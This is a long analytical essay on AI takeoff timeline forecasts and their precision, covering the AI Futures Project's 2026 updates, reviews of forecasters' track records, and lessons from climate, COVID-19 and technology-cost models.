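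However, the uncertainty is now about the present. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this result was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's surveys also suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The next table shows the formula's result for each of these values, with the required uplift kept at 20.

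| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

Researchers could narrow this range with better experiments. Kokotajlo had said in December that regular studies of coding uplift would give a better trend than time horizons, and that he would revise his estimates if he had such studies. His reason for the August change therefore predated the bad result.

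All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He called this some reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and those inputs feed into the same equations for computation, staff and AI's help with research, so an error in the equations would affect every date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

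The published ranges were still wide. Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. He listed unknown factors as a reason to move his median later, and Lifland again did the same.

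In the August update, the group also clarified that its dates assume companies go as fast as technically possible. It admitted that it had been inconsistent about this before. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. A small part of the change since December may therefore come from forecasters answering a slightly different question.

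### An acceleration the model thought unlikely

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used it to calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. The assessment put the overall pace at 1.9 times the historical rate and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

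Under Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive in the group, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would have sped up progress this much by November 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, explains that the group also used a model to reproduce the path of AI 2027, which did not reach a speedup of 1.7 until about April 2027. Progress due to AI was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario. *Introducing AI 2027* had presented that scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In February, AI's help with research had been among the quantities furthest behind the scenario.

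All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they have called for a pause. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's change was larger, since his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

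The group used several methods to get new dates. Most are simple extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on a capability index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
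| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Employees' reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months, and the methods have known biases. Extending the recent improvement in research taste ignores any further acceleration, so the resulting date may be too late. Employees may exaggerate their own uplift, which would make the date based on their estimates too early, though their uplift could grow faster than exponentially. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR misjudged it, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

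The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed to predict the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues kept its equations and parameter ranges but discarded every run in which AI's help did not match the new estimate. This filtering is right if the model is sound and the world is following one of its rare runs. But a surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose that in August a reader was 80 percent confident in the model and thought a better one would give such an acceleration a 30 percent chance. The model gave it a 4 percent chance, so once it happened, the reader's confidence in the model should have fallen to about 35 percent. Filtering leaves out this step because the remaining runs all use the same equations.

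It also treats the 1.7 as more certain than it is. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3, in which case AI's part, at 80 percent, would be only 1.24. When the group also required runs to match a rough estimate of 1.2 for the acceleration in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the runs that reached 1.7 by November had typically been rising even faster.

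Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong. They tried new parameter values and changes to the equations, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns AI that falls just short of fully automating coding. In December the group had moved its dates later mainly by reducing the help its model assumed from AI before coding is fully automated, yet METR's evidence suggests that this help is large. This does not show that the old model was right, because its large early speed-ups came partly from a bug.

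### Was there a miss at all?

The 4 percent result comes from comparing the model with a number nobody measured directly. As the Chinese report notes, the public evidence is much better for the 1.9 figure than for the 80 percent figure, and the 1.7 figure depends on both.

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of capability and efficiency gave a 49 percent figure, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) later argued that AI may account for much less of the faster progress. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but not faster growth in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computation. Tadepalli calculates that if this supply grew twice as fast as usual, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped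 no more than before. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else, so the result would still be surprising, but less so.

Tadepalli also asked what trade-offs the large uplifts reported by Anthropic's employees would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12. The survey covers a different company, and because it compares new AI with older AI, it leaves out whatever uplift GPT-5.2 had already provided. Tadepalli expects the true acceleration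 to be higher, but if it is anywhere near 1.1, there may be no substantial acceleration for the August model to explain.

Evidence from everyday work also points to slower progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027's projections were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. At four months per doubling, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress. Employees' work is messier than METR's test tasks, so the two kinds of horizon need not match. A forecaster can allow for the gap by requiring a longer horizon on METR's tasks, but Kokotajlo's change in April was only threefold, which is small compared with the gaps Naam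 found.

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, its evidence covers only the automation of AI research. Tadepalli points out that many sceptics accept that AI research may be automated soon but expect progress in other fields to wait for data that AI companies cannot easily collect. METR's report doesn't address that disagreement, so it supports the group's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher much more strongly than the group's forecast for all white-collar work.

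In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction, but asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change the date, so he wants plans that would work whether or not 2027 is the decisive year.

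### False precision or a useful surprise

The case for false accuracy is strongest for the August forecasts. The AI Futures Project published medians to the month and said it felt somewhat more confident, partly because its methods gave similar results. Within three months it had adopted much earlier dates because of one outside assessment, though its adjustments for unknown errors had mostly moved the dates later. The figure of less than 4 percent was also too precise, because it came from counting runs of a model whose ranges the forecasters had largely chosen by judgement.

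One unlikely result does not prove poor calibration, and Kokotajlo's ranges for the milestones may still prove accurate. He gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027. His August model did worst at forecasting the speed-up at a particular time, for which his range seems to have been too narrow.

That speed-up is also the best argument for the model. People could estimate it before any of the milestones arrived, and because the model had given it a probability, the disagreement was visible within days. Without those numbers, the group could have read METR's report in November and believed they had expected something similar all along. The comparison also showed which part of the model to examine.

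Some of this benefit did not need the full model, because a forecaster who had only written down a range for the speed-up in November 2026 could have noticed the same surprise. The model also connected that speed-up with research taste, computation and the dates of later milestones, but those connections are the part in doubt. The group relied on simple extrapolations in November, which suggests that it shared that doubt.

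Researchers can soon check another of the filtered model's predictions. In its typical run, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests this skill, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. The rare runs behind the February 2027 date will look more plausible if AI does as well on research problems without clear answers. If it does much worse, the model will have matched METR's estimate for the wrong reason.

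## Forecasts made without models, and the value of precise numbers

The AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported in November. Even a weak model is worth having if people forecast worse without one. By late 2026, several researchers had checked forecasts made without models against what AI had actually done.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

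Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed a year and a half of predictions, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

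Todd compared forecasts that gave a number and a date with the latest measurements. Many of the forecasts came from a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. On the two benchmarks in the table, his own forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
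| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
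| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

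The panel's experts were less wrong than the 2054 date suggests. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered, in August and September 2025. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60 percent chance by 2040 is about 6 percent a year, so an early solution was unlikely on this view but plausible.

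Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also compared benchmark gains in percentage points instead of ratios. If scores grow by a steady percentage, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but he had treated it as equal to one from 10 to 12 percent.

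Todd's list makes the case look stronger than it is. He chose the items, and the same acceleration affected most of them, so the six forecasts that were too low may reflect one shared mistake. Of his own five formal forecasts, three fell inside his stated ranges and two were much too slow, but five forecasts are far too few to measure calibration. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

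Other reviews found smaller errors, or errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared respondents' predictions for the end of 2025 with the actual scores. Their median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Their predictions were about 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It judged their overall pace "just right", with about as many dates too early as too late. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a prize tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computation. Anyone who now adds a standard correction for excessive caution is therefore extrapolating from the past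 two years.

Company leaders did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent claims and counts a prediction that comes true late as a failure, whereas Todd asks how late it was.

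Todd's rule is less helpful over longer periods. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this forecast sceptically. January 2027 was 22 months away, so if the wait can be one to three times as long as promised, the date falls between January 2027 and September 2030. Nobody knows whether a factor taken from six-month promises applies to 22-month ones.

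### The tournament and the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament that produced the extinction estimates of 3 and 0.38 percent, has since checked the participants' short-term answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 people took part and that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

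| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, as it usually does.

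The expert panel has underestimated AI too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, about five years ahead of the forecast. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them. The questions change over time, which may be why Todd gives a higher score for the same period.

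The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80 percent success that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

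All of these scores measure how well people predicted test results, revenue and similar outcomes over one to three years. No one has a score for predicting takeoff. The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but they found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Being right about FrontierMath therefore does not yet give a forecaster special authority on what happens when AI does the research.

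Forecasting skill also does not always carry over from one subject to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI built them by taking steady trends in capability seriously. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, the technical forecasts held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo expects those subjects to play a growing part in how AI develops. AI forecasting systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still have to learn how their performance declines on less ordinary ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports a similar limit for crowds, whose probabilities on about a million questions generally matched how often events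 happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Formulas against judgement

Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two very simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

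Psychologists have known of this pattern since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules nearly always did as well or better. Lewis Goldberg later tested a rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients that added three scales of a personality questionnaire and subtracted two others. The rule was right for 70 percent of 861 patients. The 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaire answers averaged 62 percent, and the best clinician reached 67 percent.

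Robyn Dawes then showed in 1979 that if such a formula includes the right factors and counts each in the right direction, equal weights predict almost as well as carefully fitted ones, and usually better than experts. People are good at choosing which factors to consider, but they combine them less consistently than a formula does. The same clinician may judge the same file differently on two days.

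Dawes's result is the best evidence from psychology for takeoff models, because it suggests that a formula can be useful even when its parameters are guesses. But his formulas were sums, so doubling a weight by mistake would still leave most patients in roughly the right order. In the core growth equation, a small error in ε can change whether it predicts an explosion at all.

Meehl, Goldberg and Dawes could also check their formulas against outcomes, because hundreds of patients had received a diagnosis and hundreds of students had finished their courses. That was how they knew the formulas were better, and how they would have discovered a bad one. Takeoff offers no such series of cases, so nobody can say whether a takeoff model resembles Goldberg's rule or the many failed formulas that psychologists have forgotten.

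The advantage of consistency remains, and the panel's forecasts from spring 2026 show its value. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, a doubling about every seven months. The median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, or one every 39 months. The two medians need not come from the same people, and some experts may have had reason to expect a slowdown. But anyone who drew both answers as one curve would have had to explain why progress should slow more than fivefold in January 2027.

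### What rounding costs

Even people who accept forecasts by judgement often object to putting exact numbers on them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) opens with this story because many intelligence analysts still prefer words to numbers. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues found a way to test this charge of false accuracy.

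Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Participants gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The researchers rounded these numbers into coarser bins that match the language of official reports. They used two bins for phrases like "we judge", which indicate only that something is more likely than not; three for low, moderate and high confidence; and seven for the official list of probability words. They then compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts.

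Every system of rounding made the forecasts less accurate. If the finer digits were noise, rounding would have done no harm, and it might even have helped by pulling overconfident people's extreme numbers towards the middle.

The Brier score can measure the size of such a loss. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p, a forecaster who states p gets an average score of p(1 − p). Stating a rounded value m instead adds (p − m)² to that average. The table applies this formula to forecasts rounded to the middle of equal-width bins.

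| Bins | Added error if forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Added error for a forecast of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 13% |
| 3 | 6% | 110% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 270% |

Replacing numbers with seven words loses little accuracy when probabilities are middling and much more when events are rare. Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, so their losses differ from these, but the last column helps explain why the most accurate forecasters lost the most. Good forecasters more often have grounds for saying 2 percent instead of 10. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that rounding discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman told the museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Still, rounding less extreme forecasts also lost accuracy, and people didn't need unusual education or skill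 with numbers to give useful detail.

The study is evidence against the claim that world politics is too complex for exact probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about takeoff. Most of the tournament's questions looked between a month and a year ahead. Friedman and colleagues found that precision also improved accuracy on the longer questions, but even those covered much less time than a forecast for 2030. The participants also answered many questions and saw how each one turned out, which is how people learn whether the events they give a 70 percent chance happen more often than those they give 60 percent.

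Without such feedback, using numbers can make forecasters overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities became more cautious about risky actions and keener to gather more information, contrary to the fear that numbers make officials reckless. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Takeoff modellers are more like the professionals making their own estimates than like the tournament's participants, because they too must choose numbers without having seen how similar choices turned out.

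### What readers take from a precise number

A reader sees the number without the work behind it. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes 2014 experiments by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer on what people infer from a number's precision. Participants saw answers to factual questions and judged the people who gave exact answers, such as 2,611 miles, to be more confident than those who gave round ones, such as 2,600 miles. In a second experiment, 163 people played a game in which they guessed prices with help from an audience. After seeing suggestions such as $60 or $63, they preferred to take advice in later rounds from the people who had been more precise.

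The study's design did not make the precise advisers better informed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could exploit the habit of trusting precise advice. But the habit is not foolish, since someone who says a journey takes 47 minutes has probably made it before. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates made under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the people who made them tended to be more confident.

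That link doesn't hold for a simulation, because a computer running a takeoff model can print a median to the month whether its inputs are measurements or guesses. The digits don't indicate how much the modeller knows, but readers used to human advisers will take them as a sign of knowledge anyway. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision stops helping a forecaster's credibility when it seems unwarranted. Readers may not suspect this of a median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, because few of them know which parameters the forecasters guessed.

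Replacing precise numbers with vague words can also mislead readers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* reports experiments in which experts tended to choose numbers when they wanted to convey the truth and words when they wanted to sway people's beliefs. Giving a false number is harder because the speaker knows it is false, whereas "takeoff could come very soon" doesn't commit the speaker to any particular date or probability.

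Modellers could instead give a range, if readers would still trust them. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. They presented figures such as the unemployment rate alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. The verbal statement reduced trust in the figure more than the range did.

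A modeller who publishes a range therefore risks losing little trust, but for the same reason the range may do little to warn readers that a number is weak. Van der Bles and colleagues also studied facts about the present, for which statisticians can usually say how wide the range should be. Nobody can say that for a takeoff model, whose range leaves out any error in its equations.

Precision can therefore help the forecaster and mislead the reader at the same time, though not every digit does both. Suppose a model gives 31.7 percent for takeoff by some date and the figure happens to be right. Publishing 30 percent instead would worsen the expected Brier score by only about a tenth of one percent, and it would avoid signalling confidence that the evidence never justified. Replacing a well-founded 2 percent with "unlikely" is much harder to justify. A modeller can keep the unrounded figures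 for later scoring and publish rounded ones.

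## Climate, epidemic and energy models

Climate economists, epidemiologists and energy analysts have also been accused of false accuracy, and they have more evidence than AI takeoff modelers for judging whether the accusation is right. Epidemic forecasters could compare their error ranges with new death counts every week, and energy analysts had decades of prices for dozens of technologies.

### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

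The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US government has used it to judge whether rules that cut emissions are worth what they cost. Economists estimate it with integrated assessment models, which join a model of the climate to a model of the economy. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first, describes in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (2017) how economic activity produces emissions, emissions change the atmosphere and then the climate, and the climate affects people and nature.

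An economist prices a tonne of emissions by running the model twice, once as a reference and once with extra emissions in one year. The extra gas makes later years slightly warmer, which lowers economic output. The economist converts each year's loss to its present value, adds up these values and divides the total by the number of extra tonnes.

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called these models "close to useless" for policy and their apparent precision illusory. His main target was the damage function, which converts warming into lost output. Nordhaus's model multiplies output by

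L = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where T is the warming in degrees and π₁ and π₂ are constants. No economic theory leads to this formula, and nobody has the data to estimate the constants. Modellers choose values that make a few degrees of warming cost a few percent of output. Nordhaus supported his choice with a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of similar models.

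In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015; journal version 2017), Pindyck points out that someone who expects damage to rise faster could replace T² with T³. Suppose both formulas omit the π₁ term and give a loss of 3 percent of output at 3°C of warming.

| Warming | Loss with T² | Loss with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 3°C | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4°C | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 6°C | 11.0% | 19.8% |

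The two versions stay close up to 4°C, but at 6°C one gives nearly twice the loss of the other. Pindyck thinks the chance of catastrophe should drive climate policy, so the formula is least reliable at the high temperatures that matter most for policy. He also rejects Monte Carlo simulation as a remedy, because drawing π₂ at random doesn't change the exponent on temperature from 2 to 3.

The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future losses, affects the result even more. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, Nordhaus's assumptions imply a rate of about 5.5 percent, and those of the economist Nicholas Stern imply about 2 percent. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years counts as about $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's. This difference is the main reason Stern's 2007 study implied a social cost of carbon above $200, while Nordhaus got $11 in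 2011.

Some of that disagreement is ethical. Stern argues that people should not give the welfare of later generations less weight than their own, and measurement cannot settle whether he is right. The parameters of a takeoff model, however, describe facts about research, so evidence could in principle settle them.

Even the part of the chain that rests on physics contains a feedback that makes its results sensitive to small errors. If doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would alone cause W₀ degrees of warming, and feedbacks have a combined strength f, the total warming is W₀ / (1 − f). With W₀ at 1.2°C, raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6°C, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2°C. The date of a software explosion is similarly sensitive when ε is close to zero. Climate scientists can at least study the physical processes behind f. The IPCC surveyed 22 studies, which together gave an expected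 warming of 2.5 to 3°C and implied about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. Pindyck thinks even these estimates overstate what is known.

### The case for an official number

In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Metcalf and Stock (2017) reply that regulators need a number and that the right one is certainly not zero. In 2006 the US agency that sets fuel economy standards assigned no value to lower emissions because published estimates of that value varied so widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008. The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of a $14 estimate of global damage and a figure of zero for damage to the United States alone.

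From 2009 a working group of federal agencies replaced such improvised figures. It ran three models on five economic scenarios, with 10,000 random values for climate sensitivity in each combination, and weighted all models and scenarios equally. That made 150,000 runs for each of three discount rates. By 2016 the group's average estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 were $12 at 5 percent, $42 at 3 percent and $62 at 2.5 percent. At 3 percent, one run in 20 gave more than $123.

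Metcalf and Stock defend the process more than any one of these figures. The group published its assumptions, and its central estimate rose from $26 to $42 between 2010 and 2016, partly because modellers had revised their damage functions and added sea level rise. Metcalf and Stock expect studies of crops, health and storm damage to improve the functions further. They report that John Weyant, another defender, blames the uncertainty mainly on gaps in scientific and economic knowledge and wants modellers to report it better. In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), Weyant also describes a more detailed kind of model that need not combine all climate damage into a single figure. Pindyck's criticism mostly does not apply to models of that kind.

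Pindyck would replace the models with a short calculation based on expert opinion. For example, experts might give a 20 percent chance that climate change will reduce output by 10 percent in 50 years, a 10 percent chance of a 30 percent reduction and a 5 percent chance of a 50 percent reduction. The expected loss is then 7.5 percent of output. An economist would discount the loss and divide it by the emission cuts needed to prevent it.

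Pindyck's 2015 paper lets experts consult any model they like. This weakens Metcalf and Stock's objection that a panel forbidden to use integrated assessment models could not produce a transparent estimate that others could replicate. Their warning that official panels tend to balance political viewpoints is more convincing, but politics can affect modelling groups too. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how an executive order in March 2017 disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports.

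A regulator's need for a number justifies publishing an estimate but doesn't make the estimate accurate. Defending a takeoff model as the "least bad" one has the same weakness. Economists have kept improving how their models handle uncertainty, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews the newer methods. These methods still can't make up for the lack of observations of an economy after decades of extreme warming. Someone can reject the models' precision and still support action, as Pindyck does. He regards emission cuts as insurance against catastrophe, and saw a case for using the government's figure of $21 or $33 as a first carbon tax.

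### Weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Epidemic forecasters find out quickly whether they were right. From April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention worked with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts to collect forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths from many teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks and compared each with a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths in each coming week as in the latest week.

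Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline. The most accurate was an ensemble that combined all the eligible forecasts each week, with an error 39 percent lower than the baseline's. The two best individual models had errors 37 and 36 percent lower, but nobody could have known in advance which models those would be. The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts and beat the baseline in every state, although it gave the single best forecast less often than any other model.

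Combining forecasts helps when their errors differ. If one team predicts 80 deaths, another predicts 130 and 100 people die, the average is off by only five. But when the epidemic changed direction, most models made the same error, predicting too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and so did the ensemble that combined them. In some waves, fewer than 80 percent of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95 percent ranges.

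Across the whole period, none of the 28 models had 95 percent ranges that contained the outcome 95 percent of the time. The figure was 90 percent for the ensemble, about 79 percent for the median model and 31 percent for the worst. The forecasts looked only one to four weeks ahead, and the teams saw new results every week. Takeoff modellers get no such feedback, so they should expect their own ranges to be too narrow.

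Forecasts also got worse the further ahead they looked, with errors about 76 percent higher at four weeks than at one. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week, largely because they underestimated the chance of new surges. But the baseline got worse even faster over the first month, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four. A model can therefore become more useful as its accuracy falls, if the simple alternative gets worse faster.

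More data did not guarantee a better forecast. Of the seven best individual models, four used data beyond counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, and three did not. The best models included some that modeled how the disease spreads and others that mostly extended past curves.

### The falling cost of solar power

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the simple rule that a technology's cost will keep falling at its recent average rate. For each year in their records, they calculated the rate using only the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer.

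The rule comes with a formula for its own errors. Random shocks to a technology's cost accumulate from year to year, and a mistake in the estimated rate does more damage the further ahead one looks. For a forecast h years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

Forecast errors are measured in the logarithm of cost, in units of the technology's estimated year-to-year variance. For a forecast based on five past changes, the typical error is five times the one-year error at ten years ahead and nine times at 20 years.

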